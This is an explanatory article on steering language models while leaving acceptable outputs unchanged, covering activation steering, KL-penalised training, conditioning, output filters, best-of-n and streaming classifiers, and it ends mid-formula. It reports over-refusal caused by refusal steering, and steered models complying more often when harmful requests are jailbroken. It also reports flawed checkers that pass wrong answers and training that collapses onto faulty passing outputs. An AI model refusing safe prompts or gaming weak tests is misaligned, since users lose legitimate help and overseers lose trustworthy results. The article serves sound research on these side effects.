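# Steering methods that leave already-acceptable model outputs untouched

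## What it means to leave an acceptable output untouched

Developers of language and image models often want to change how a finished model behaves on a small share of its inputs. A chat model may answer nearly every question sensibly but still explain how to commit fraud when someone puts the request in a story. Steering methods correct such outputs without building a new model. Some train the model further, while others edit its internal computation, change how it chooses words, or check the text it has written. Most can also alter outputs that were already acceptable, some much more often than others.

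*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how steering a model on every prompt can damage acceptable outputs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, resisted an average of 48% of attacks across seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get round a model's training to refuse. Adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal state on every prompt raised that figure to 100%, but it also affected harmless prompts. The XSTest question set includes safe questions that are easily mistaken for dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The share of these that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81% to 65%.

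Steering a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make its other answers less accurate, as well as causing needless refusals. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a refusal-related component inside Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. On one test set, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 58% to 96%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 69% to 36%. The researchers found no refusals among the MMLU answers, so the drop came from wrong answers. The model had also become much more likely to pick option C than any other.

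### How a language model generates text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it picks "all", it appends that token to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the program picks a special token that ends the response.

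*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) starts from the fact that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities at each step. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each token depends on the model's earlier output, so changing one token can change the rest of the text.

Between the tokens and the probabilities lies a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more of them by the count Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of their textbook. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Each layer then adds two things to that vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on the one token alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large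 Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the vector (LN), multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score per token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

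$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

The numbers in $W_U$ and in the layers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they don't change between prompts. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text.

A developer can intervene at four points along this route. Further training changes the weights, so it can affect the model's output on any input. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes $h_\ell$ at chosen layers, as Sheng and colleagues did with their refusal direction. The change carries into the layers above, and attention spreads it to later tokens. Guidance alters the next-token probabilities after the model computes them and before the program samples from them. An output filter checks the finished text and passes it, blocks it or triggers another sample. Diffusion models, which make images by removing random noise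 in one or more steps, also have weights and activations, and guidance acts on their denoising.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat prompting as another way to adapt a model. Prompting also has side effects. When O'Brien and colleagues put an instruction to consider safety before the user's text, Phi-3 Mini refused 55.2% of safe XSTest questions, up from 21.6%.

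### Acceptable outputs, benign inputs and collateral change

An acceptable output already passes the test that the intervention is meant to enforce. The base model is the model before the intervention, and its outputs are the reference for judging whether anything has changed. The term here includes models trained beyond pretraining, such as the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Sheng and colleagues edited, although textbooks often reserve it for models that have only been pretrained. A benign input is one on which the base model already behaves acceptably, so the intervention should leave that behaviour alone. Collateral change is any difference the intervention makes to behaviour that was already acceptable.

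A test can miss collateral changes. If it checks only whether the model helped with something harmful, then "I can't help with that" passes, even as a reply to someone who asked who created Superman. An intervention that replaces a good answer with that refusal has swapped one output the test accepts for another, so only a comparison with the base model reveals the change. Improvements are collateral changes too. Sheng and colleagues' method, which they built to spare harmless prompts, raised the GSM8K score from 81% to 84%. That gain is welcome, but some of the answers must have changed.

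The word "benign" is somewhat imprecise because it describes an input, while acceptability is a property of an output. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in a thousand samples is not strictly benign, but steering should still leave the other 999 outputs untouched. Most experiments avoid this issue by classifying whole prompts as harmful or harmless.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish efficacy, which is success in changing the intended property, from specificity, which is changing only that property. They look for side effects in general abilities such as fluency and mathematics, in behaviour closely related to the target, and in that related behaviour under hostile or unfamiliar prompts. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they surveyed, most checked general abilities at best, and none used hostile prompts.

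### Same text, same distribution, same quality

"Untouched" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a method can satisfy one while failing another.

Under the strictest standard, the base model and the modified model must write the same text, token for token, from every random seed. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so that a program can repeat its sampling exactly. Agreement on one seed proves little, because an intervention can change a token's probability without changing which token is picked. Suppose the sampler lays the four tokens above along a line from 0 to 1, with "all" covering 0 to 0.44, and the seed produces a draw of 0.30. The sampler picks "all", and it would still pick "all" if an intervention raised that token's probability to 0.50.

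A looser standard requires only the same distribution over texts, meaning that every possible text keeps its probability, whichever seed produces it. If "the" moves to the front of the line, so that it covers 0 to 0.33, and all four probabilities stay the same, the draw of 0.30 now yields "the". The text from this seed has changed, but a user who asks many times will see the same words at the same rates. Identical text from every seed guarantees an identical distribution, but the converse is false, as this example shows.

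Keeping the same judged quality is an even looser standard. Suppose a model is asked how to wrap a present, and it answers with a numbered list half the time and a paragraph half the time. If a judge likes both equally, an intervention that makes the model always write the list changes the distribution but not the average score. With a fixed judge, the average score can't change unless the distribution does, because it depends only on how probable each text is. Sheng and colleagues measured judged quality on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares answers and the base model scores 50 by construction. The refusal direction lowered the score to 10.4, while their more selective method kept it at 48.1, but we can't tell from that score how many answers stayed the same.

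A small experiment in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) shows how the standards differ on actual text. The researchers steered a language model away from the subject of bananas, a stand-in for toxic content, and then gave it the opening of a fairy tale. The base model continued with an old man who lived in the forest and had two sons. Under one ordinary steering method, the continuation was instead about creating an instance of a "User" class in programming. When the researchers added a gate, a small classifier that sets how strongly to steer each token, the continuation was again about an old man, now with many children whom he loved very much. This is about as good a story opening as the original, but the text is different, and one sample cannot show whether the distribution moved.

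Even the base model can fail the strictest standard when researchers compare it with itself. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows the company Thinking Machines Lab in attributing to batching much of the variation that users see even when the program always picks the most likely token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range that includes "all" and "the" in the example above.

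Engineers can remove the variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that image generators show the same dependence on batches, and that no comparable fix for them is known to have been evaluated. A same-seed comparison therefore needs a noise floor, the amount by which two runs of the unmodified model already differ.

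### KL divergence

For the middle standard, the same distribution, the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome and averages these logarithms, weighted by $P$. The result is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

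Take a base model $B$ that gives an acceptable reply to some prompt 90% of the time and an unacceptable one 10% of the time, and a modified model $M$ that brings the split to 99% and 1%. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, B) = 0.99 \ln \tfrac{0.99}{0.90} + 0.01 \ln \tfrac{0.01}{0.10} \approx 0.071$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(B \,\|\, M) = 0.90 \ln \tfrac{0.90}{0.99} + 0.10 \ln \tfrac{0.10}{0.01} \approx 0.144$$

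The two orders disagree by a factor of two, and the disagreement becomes drastic if the modified model stops giving unacceptable replies altogether. With $M$ first, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.105 nats. With $B$ first it is infinite, because the formula divides by the zero probability that $M$ assigns to something $B$ used to do. Putting the base model first thus makes a complete correction look infinitely drastic. Putting the modified model first reserves the infinite penalty for outputs that the base model would never have produced, which is the more sensible worry when the aim is to delete some behaviour and add none. (The figure of 0.105 is also what conditioning costs here, that is, removing the unacceptable outputs and rescaling the rest.)

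KL divergence adds up over a text because the text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts is therefore the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over texts from the first distribution. Even a small drift of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens.

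KL divergence over all outputs doesn't show which outputs changed. Suppose the base model's acceptable replies split evenly into lists and paragraphs, 45% each, with 10% harmful replies as before. Deleting the harmful replies and rescaling gives 50% lists and 50% paragraphs, a KL divergence of 0.105 nats. Another intervention could leave every harmful reply in place and shift the rest to about 66% lists and 24% paragraphs. Its KL divergence is also about 0.105 nats, but all of it is collateral change. A small KL divergence over all outputs therefore doesn't prove that the acceptable ones were preserved. Checking that requires measuring the divergence separately on benign inputs.

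### Inputs to correct and inputs to protect

Measuring a method's effect on benign inputs requires specifying those inputs, which people do in practice with examples. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues define three sets. The source set contains examples of the behaviour to correct, the target set contains examples of the behaviour the developer wants instead, and the control set contains neutral examples that the intervention should leave alone. Earlier activation-steering methods mostly computed their edits from source and target examples only, so their fitting data included no examples of what to leave alone.

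The control set and the target set can sometimes contain the same kind of text. If the aim is to make toxic text non-toxic, ordinary non-toxic text is both the goal and the thing to preserve. For that task the researchers drew 32 toxic sentences as sources, 32 non-toxic ones as targets and another 32 non-toxic ones as controls. When the target is narrow, the two sets must differ. In the banana experiment the targets were refusals, and a method that learned to shift everything towards them would have refused everything. The controls there were sentences with the same form as the sources but on other subjects. For example, a source sentence giving the banana plant's scientific name had a control giving the domestic cat's.

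Which outputs to change and which to protect depends on the task, and refusals can be among the protected outputs. Goyal and Daumé studied steering that makes an over-cautious model more willing to answer. Their sources were harmless questions that the model wrongly refused, their targets were helpful answers, and the behaviour to protect was its refusal of harmful requests. The steered models mostly kept refusing harmful requests that were plainly worded. When a jailbreak preceded the same requests, the models complied substantially more often than before steering, even with methods that used harmful requests as controls during fitting.

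## The smallest change that meets a target

Control engineers have a standard tool, the safety filter, for correcting bad commands while leaving good ones alone. It sits between a controller, such as a drone's autopilot, and the machine it steers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts as a monitor that checks whether a proposed command keeps the system safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for replacing commands that fail the check.

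Many of these filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall: its rate of change must be at least $-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. At the edge of the safe set $h$ is zero, so it may not fall at all and the system stays inside. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$, which is the one the controller proposed:

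$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

If the nominal command already meets the condition, nothing is nearer to it than itself, and it passes unchanged.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, with its speed as the command and its distance from the wall as $h$. If $\alpha(h) = h$, its speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance in metres. The filter leaves a nominal speed of 3 m/s unchanged at 10 metres from the wall, but at 2 metres it lowers the speed to 2 m/s, the nearest allowed value. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly and has no limits, the correction has a closed form. Its size is proportional to how far the nominal command falls short of the condition, and it is zero when the command meets the condition.

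The filter changed the 3 m/s command even though the robot would not have hit the wall immediately. The acceptance test here is the barrier condition, and engineers can choose different barrier functions for the same machine, often with safe sets smaller than the largest possible one. A switching filter is less strict because it leaves the nominal command alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the fallback. However, the motion becomes erratic when the controller keeps pushing the system towards that edge.

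When noise makes certainty impossible, engineers can require a minimum probability of staying safe. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) first compute a lower bound on that probability. If the bound meets the required level, they certify the system unchanged. Otherwise, they correct it only in the regions that may contribute to the danger.

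### Small steps and small totals

A filter that makes the smallest correction at every step may not make the smallest total correction. A command that is admissible now can still take a drone to a place where it needs large corrections a second later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the least total correction needed from any given state onward, measured as a sum of squared changes to the command. Their filter penalises commands that the network predicts will raise this total. The filter always enforces the barrier condition, so under the paper's assumptions a bad estimate can cause unnecessary corrections but can't make the drone unsafe.

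They tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting points not used in training. The ordinary filter's corrections summed to 200.5 on average and the new filter's to 101.3, about half. A controller that planned 15 steps ahead did better, at 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the new filter.

The new filter reduced the total correction partly by changing admissible commands. In one run, the first nominal command met the barrier condition, and the ordinary filter passed it. The new filter made a correction of 0.72, because the network predicted that passing the command unchanged would add about 2 to the total. Over the whole run, the new filter's corrections came to 93.6, against 218.0 for the ordinary filter. Leaving every acceptable step alone can therefore conflict with keeping the total change small, and a designer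 sometimes has to choose between them. The same choice arises with text, where the steps are tokens and the total is the change to the whole output.

### The nearest distribution over texts

For a language model, "nearest" refers to distributions over texts, and KL divergence, with the modified model first, measures the distance between them.

Let $B$ be the base model's distribution for some prompt and $z$ the total probability it gives to acceptable outputs. Let $M$ be any modified distribution that gives them total probability $a$. Write $B_+$ and $M_+$ for the two distributions restricted to acceptable outputs and rescaled to sum to one, and $B_-$ and $M_-$ for the same thing with unacceptable outputs. The probability of a text is the probability of its group times its share within the group, so the logarithm in the KL formula splits in two:

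$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \| B) = a \ln\frac{a}{z} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-z} + a\,D_{\text{KL}}(M_+ \| B_+) + (1-a)\,D_{\text{KL}}(M_- \| B_-)$$

The first two terms depend only on $a$ and $z$, so they are the same for every modification that reaches the target. The last two are never negative, and they vanish only when the shares within each group match the base model's. The nearest distribution is therefore

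$$Q_a(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{z}\,B(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is acceptable} \\[1ex] \dfrac{1-a}{1-z}\,B(y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the smallest change that meets a target multiplies the probability of every acceptable text by one number and the probability of every unacceptable text by another. For instance, to raise the share of acceptable outputs from 90% to 99%, it multiplies the probability of each acceptable text by 1.1 and of each unacceptable text by 0.1.

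At $a = 1$, unacceptable texts have zero probability, and the result is the base model conditioned on acceptability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that this is the closest distribution to the base model among those made up entirely of acceptable outputs. Its divergence from the base model is $-\ln z$: 2.3 nats if the base model gets the prompt right one time in ten, 0.69 if half the time, and 0.001 if it fails once in a thousand. If every output is already acceptable, $z$ is 1, the divergence is zero and the distribution doesn't change, just as a safety filter leaves an admissible command unchanged.

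The target has to be "at least $a$" for this to work. If a developer asks for exactly 99% acceptable outputs and the base model's outputs on some prompt are already 99.9% acceptable, the nearest distribution that meets the target would raise the share of unacceptable outputs from 0.1% to 1%.

Conditioning multiplies the probability of each acceptable text by $1/z$, where $z$ is the original probability of drawing an acceptable text, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. This doesn't change the relative odds of acceptable texts. A program can sample from the conditioned distribution by redrawing until a text is acceptable, so an acceptable first draw is kept word for word.

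Producing the same distribution token by token requires predicting how the text will end. The exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by the chance that the text will end acceptably after that token, divided by the chance before it. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "Yes" and always end acceptably, and the other half begin with "Well" and end acceptably one time in ten. Conditioning raises the share of answers that open with "Yes" to 91%, a change of 0.60 nats from the base model. A method that leaves the first token alone and repairs the answer afterwards keeps the openings at 50% each, but the total change is 1.15 nats. The ordinary drone filter similarly passes the first command and then has to make a larger correction later.

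### The cost of any other change

Some modifications reach the same success rate by a longer route, and the excess-KL theorem of Wang, Zhao and colleagues gives the exact difference. For any $M$ that produces acceptable outputs with probability $a$, strictly between 0 and 1,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \| B) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q_a \| B) = D_{\text{KL}}(M \| Q_a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, Q_a(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \ge 0$$

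where $h_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. The proof is short. $Q_a$ differs from $B$ by a factor that takes only two values, one for acceptable texts and one for the rest. The average logarithm of that factor depends on $a$ alone, so it is the same under $M$ as under $Q_a$ and cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the divergence of $M$ from $Q_a$, which the chain rule for KL divergence spreads over the tokens.

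The paper states the theorem for self-distillation, a training method in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra material, such as a correct solution. That copy may favour the format and phrasing of the solution it saw over other equally correct answers. The proof uses only the success rate of self-distillation, so the result applies to any kind of steering. For example, if an intervention only turns paragraphs into lists and leaves every harmful reply in place, the same success rate could be reached without changing the model, so all of the divergence is excess.

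Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result with the base model first in the KL divergence. For targets below 100%, $Q_a$ is still the nearest distribution, so the order changes only the size of the divergence. Inferring extra forgetting from excess divergence requires a separate, empirical assumption.

### Rewards with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually reaches for a target less directly. The developer assigns each output $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and trains the model to maximise

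$$J(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(M \| B)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. To find the best $M$, define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$T(y) = \frac{B(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y B(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $T$ into the KL formula gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \| T) = D_{\text{KL}}(M \| B) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}[r(y)] + \ln Z$$

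and therefore

$$J(M) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(M \| T)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $M$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $M$ equals $T$, which is the exponential-tilting solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as an update on evidence, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the weight of the evidence for each output.

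For two outputs $y$ and $y'$, the solution gives the odds

$$\frac{T(y)}{T(y')} = \frac{B(y)}{B(y')}\; e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta}$$

With a pass/fail reward, 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, the exponent is zero whenever both outputs are acceptable. Their relative odds are then the same as under the base model, and $T$ equals $Q_a$, the smallest change that reaches $T$'s success rate $a$. With a graded reward, one acceptable output can score higher than another, which shifts the odds in its favour. A smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger.

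*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) illustrates the pass/fail case with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which two separate regions earn the same reward. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, kept using both regions at every nonzero KL penalty tested. But self-distillation ended up using only the region that the base model slightly preferred, regardless of the penalty.

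The success rate that a given $\beta$ produces depends on the prompt. A pass/fail reward multiplies the odds of an acceptable output by $e^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta = 0.455$ multiplies them by 9. That raises a 10% success rate to 50%, a 50% rate to 90%, and a 90% rate to almost 99%. Dymetman argues for specifying the success rate and working back to $\beta$, since the same $\beta$ can correspond to very different targets. A base model that starts at 10% needs $\beta = 0.228$ to reach 90%, while one that starts at 90% needs no change. No positive $\beta$ removes unacceptable outputs completely. Conditioning on acceptability does remove them, and it is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

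Real training may miss this optimum. If the developer drops the penalty, a model that always gives one acceptable answer earns the same reward as one that keeps the base model's full variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of training without the penalty and finds that the initially most probable correct answer ends up with all the probability. This happens because the updates compound, even though that answer earns no more reward than the other correct ones.

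A small penalty may not prevent this either. In a toy model by Dymetman, a text is three tokens long and acceptable if the first and last match, but the trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent the conditioned distribution. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best solution found put 97% of the probability on one of the nine acceptable texts. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the conditioned distribution but produced more unacceptable texts, and at a low $\beta$ a small gain in success outweighs a large loss of variety.

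### Four outputs, worked through

Suppose a model has four possible outputs to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first two are acceptable. Conditioning on acceptability divides the first two probabilities by 0.8, giving 0.625 and 0.375. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223 nats.

Suppose a developer uses graded rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with $\beta = 0.25$. The multipliers are $e^4 \approx 54.6$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$, 1 and 1. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 27.30, 2.22, 0.15 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 29.72, gives the optimum below. The last column shows the smallest change that reaches the same success rate, 99.3%.

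| | Base model | Conditioning | Graded reward | Smallest change, same success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (acceptable) | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.919 | 0.621 |
| Output 2 (acceptable) | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.372 |
| Output 3 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Output 4 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.223 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The graded reward changes the model more than twice as much as that success rate requires. The extra 0.24 nats all come from reweighting the acceptable outputs. The odds of output 1 against output 2, for example, rose from 1.7 to 12.3. A pass/fail reward with the same $\beta$ would have reached 99.5% with a change of 0.20 nats and left those odds at 1.7.

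The reordering happens even when there is nothing to correct. If the base model never produced outputs 3 and 4, it would give the other two 62.5% and 37.5% of the time. A pass/fail reward would not change these probabilities at any $\beta$. The graded reward would move them to 92.5% and 7.5%, again a divergence of 0.24 nats. The developer may want this change if the grades measure something that matters to users, but it is still a collateral change on a benign input.

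### Faults that the test misses

Conditioning keeps the relative odds of all outputs that pass the test, so it also keeps every fault that the test can't detect. Suppose output 2 is a computer program with a bug that the tests never trigger. Conditioning raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.375, although users get fewer faulty programs overall (37.5% instead of 50%). In general, conditioning divides the probability of an undetected fault by $z$, so if only one output in ten passes, hidden faults become ten times as frequent.

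There is evidence from code generation that this matters in practice. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied models that generate programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code's behavior. The share of false positives, programs that pass but are wrong, grew with the number of attempts. This happens because easy tasks yield a correct program early, and on the hard tasks that remain, a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized false positives heavily enough, the best number of attempts was zero. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three coding benchmarks that a model's false-positive rate is tied to its single-attempt accuracy, so the same test can be adequate for one model and too weak for another.

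A test can have large flaws with simple causes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) probed flawed automatic checkers with generated test cases. One math checker accepted 83% of wrong answers because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. A checker for software commands accepted 87% of incorrect ones, including some that called the wrong tool. Stricter versions accepted none of the wrong cases. The cases were generated to find flaws, so the rates on ordinary model outputs could be much lower.

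A larger change could do better only by using information that the test doesn't provide. In the four-output example, the graded reward cut output 2 to 7.5%, which would be an improvement if the lower grade reflected the bug. If the grade reflected length or tone instead, the faulty program could just as easily have received the higher grade. Conditioning at least keeps hidden faults at the same share of passing outputs as before. Training can instead collapse onto one or two passing outputs, and if those are faulty, the model will produce faulty outputs nearly every time and still score close to 100%.

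## Filtering finished outputs

An output filter acts on the text a model writes, without changing the model itself. After the base model generates a reply, a classifier, often a smaller language model trained for the task, scores how likely the reply is to be unacceptable. If the score is below a threshold, the filter sends the reply unchanged. Otherwise it can block the reply and show a refusal, sample another reply from the same model, have a model rewrite the faulty part, or pass the request to a different model.

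On a benign input, the filter can change an acceptable output only through a false positive. Every output it doesn't flag meets even the strictest standard, the same text from the same seed, because the filter leaves the base model's weights, activations and next-token probabilities unchanged. In a long conversation, a false positive can also affect later replies, because the refusal becomes part of the model's context.

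### A million benign requests

Suppose a service receives a million benign requests and its filter has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The filter replaces 1,000 good answers with refusals and leaves the other 999,000 unchanged. At a rate of 0.38% it replaces 3,800, and at 0.05% it replaces 500.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly acceptable replies. Suppose a filter checks a million benign replies and 100 harmful ones, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also blocks 1,000 benign replies, which are 91% of everything it blocks. At 0.01%, it blocks 100 benign replies, which are still about half of the total.

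The average rate also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. If 1% of benign requests concern chemistry and all 500 mistakes fall on them, the filter blocks answers to one in 20 benign chemistry questions and to no other benign requests.

### Drawing again until a reply passes

A program that discards flagged replies and keeps drawing until one passes samples from the conditioned distribution, the smallest change that removes every unacceptable output. With $B(y)$ the base probability of an acceptable text $y$ and $z$ the total probability of acceptable texts, the program returns $y$ on the first draw with probability $B(y)$, on the second with probability $(1-z)B(y)$, and so on:

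$$B(y)\left[1 + (1-z) + (1-z)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac{B(y)}{z}$$

The average number of draws is $1/z$, which is 1.001 if the model fails once in a thousand, 1.11 if it fails once in ten, and 10 if it succeeds once in ten. Almost all the extra computing therefore goes to the prompts that need correction.

For some harmful requests, nearly every reply is unacceptable, so a real system needs a limit on the number of draws and a refusal to fall back on. If the limit is 10 and each draw has a 10% chance of being acceptable, all 10 draws fail 35% of the time.

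Because the classifier is fallible, the program conditions on what the classifier accepts, which differs slightly from what is acceptable. If the classifier wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the replies to a benign prompt, redrawing moves the distribution by $-\ln(1-f)$ nats, or about 0.001 at $f = 0.1\%$, and the user gets another good reply instead of a refusal. Redrawing helps much less if the classifier reacts to the subject of the question, because it may then flag every redraw.

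### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ selection also uses only text that the base model wrote. It draws $n$ replies to every prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. However, the scores usually rank acceptable replies against each other, so the method changes outputs even when nothing needs correcting.

The size of the change has a simple formula if no two outputs tie. Let $u$ be the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores lower than a given output. For one draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence from the base model is

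$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.19 nats for $n = 2$, 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 1.84 for $n = 16$. For language models, whose outputs are discrete, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound. With the base model first in the divergence, the bound is $n - 1 - \ln n$, which is 12.2 nats at $n = 16$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the first formula with exact values for uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 outcomes. The formula is close when $n$ is much smaller than the number of outcomes, but for larger $n$ it keeps growing after the true divergence levels off.

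The four-output example from the previous section shows where the change comes from. Only outputs 1 and 2 are acceptable. Their graded scores are 1 and 0.5, and outputs 3 and 4 both score 0.

| | Base model | Resampling until acceptance | Best of 4, pass/fail score | Best of 4, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 (acceptable) | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.938 |
| Output 2 (acceptable) | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.061 |
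| Outputs 3 and 4 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Average draws | 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 4 |

With a pass/fail score and ties broken at random, best-of-4 amounts to resampling with a limit of four draws, and the odds between the two acceptable outputs stay at 1.7 to 1. Graded scores give the same success rate but raise the odds to 15 to 1. If the base model produced only output 1 (62.5% of the time) and output 2 (37.5%), resampling would change nothing, but graded best-of-4 would shift them to 98% and 2%, a collateral change of 0.38 nats.

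### Checking a reply while it streams

Chat services usually show a reply as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the finished text makes users wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming filter built at Anthropic. After each token, the filter's classifier uses the text so far to score how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

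A false positive then leaves the user with half an answer. The program can't discard the whole text and draw again, because the user has already seen part of it. It could redraw from the stopping point, but each opening would still be as likely as under the base model. In the earlier example, where answers begin with "Yes" or "Well", keeping the probabilities of the openings fixed raised the total change from 0.60 to 1.15 nats.

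Streaming also gives the classifier more chances to cut off an acceptable reply by mistake, since a single high score ends the reply. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a 500-token reply would have a 0.05% chance of being cut off and a 5,000-token reply a 0.5% chance. Scores on neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real risk probably grows more slowly with length.

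Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels describe whole conversations. Two conversations may share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the predicted chance of harm throughout that opening towards 50%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead weight the error at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

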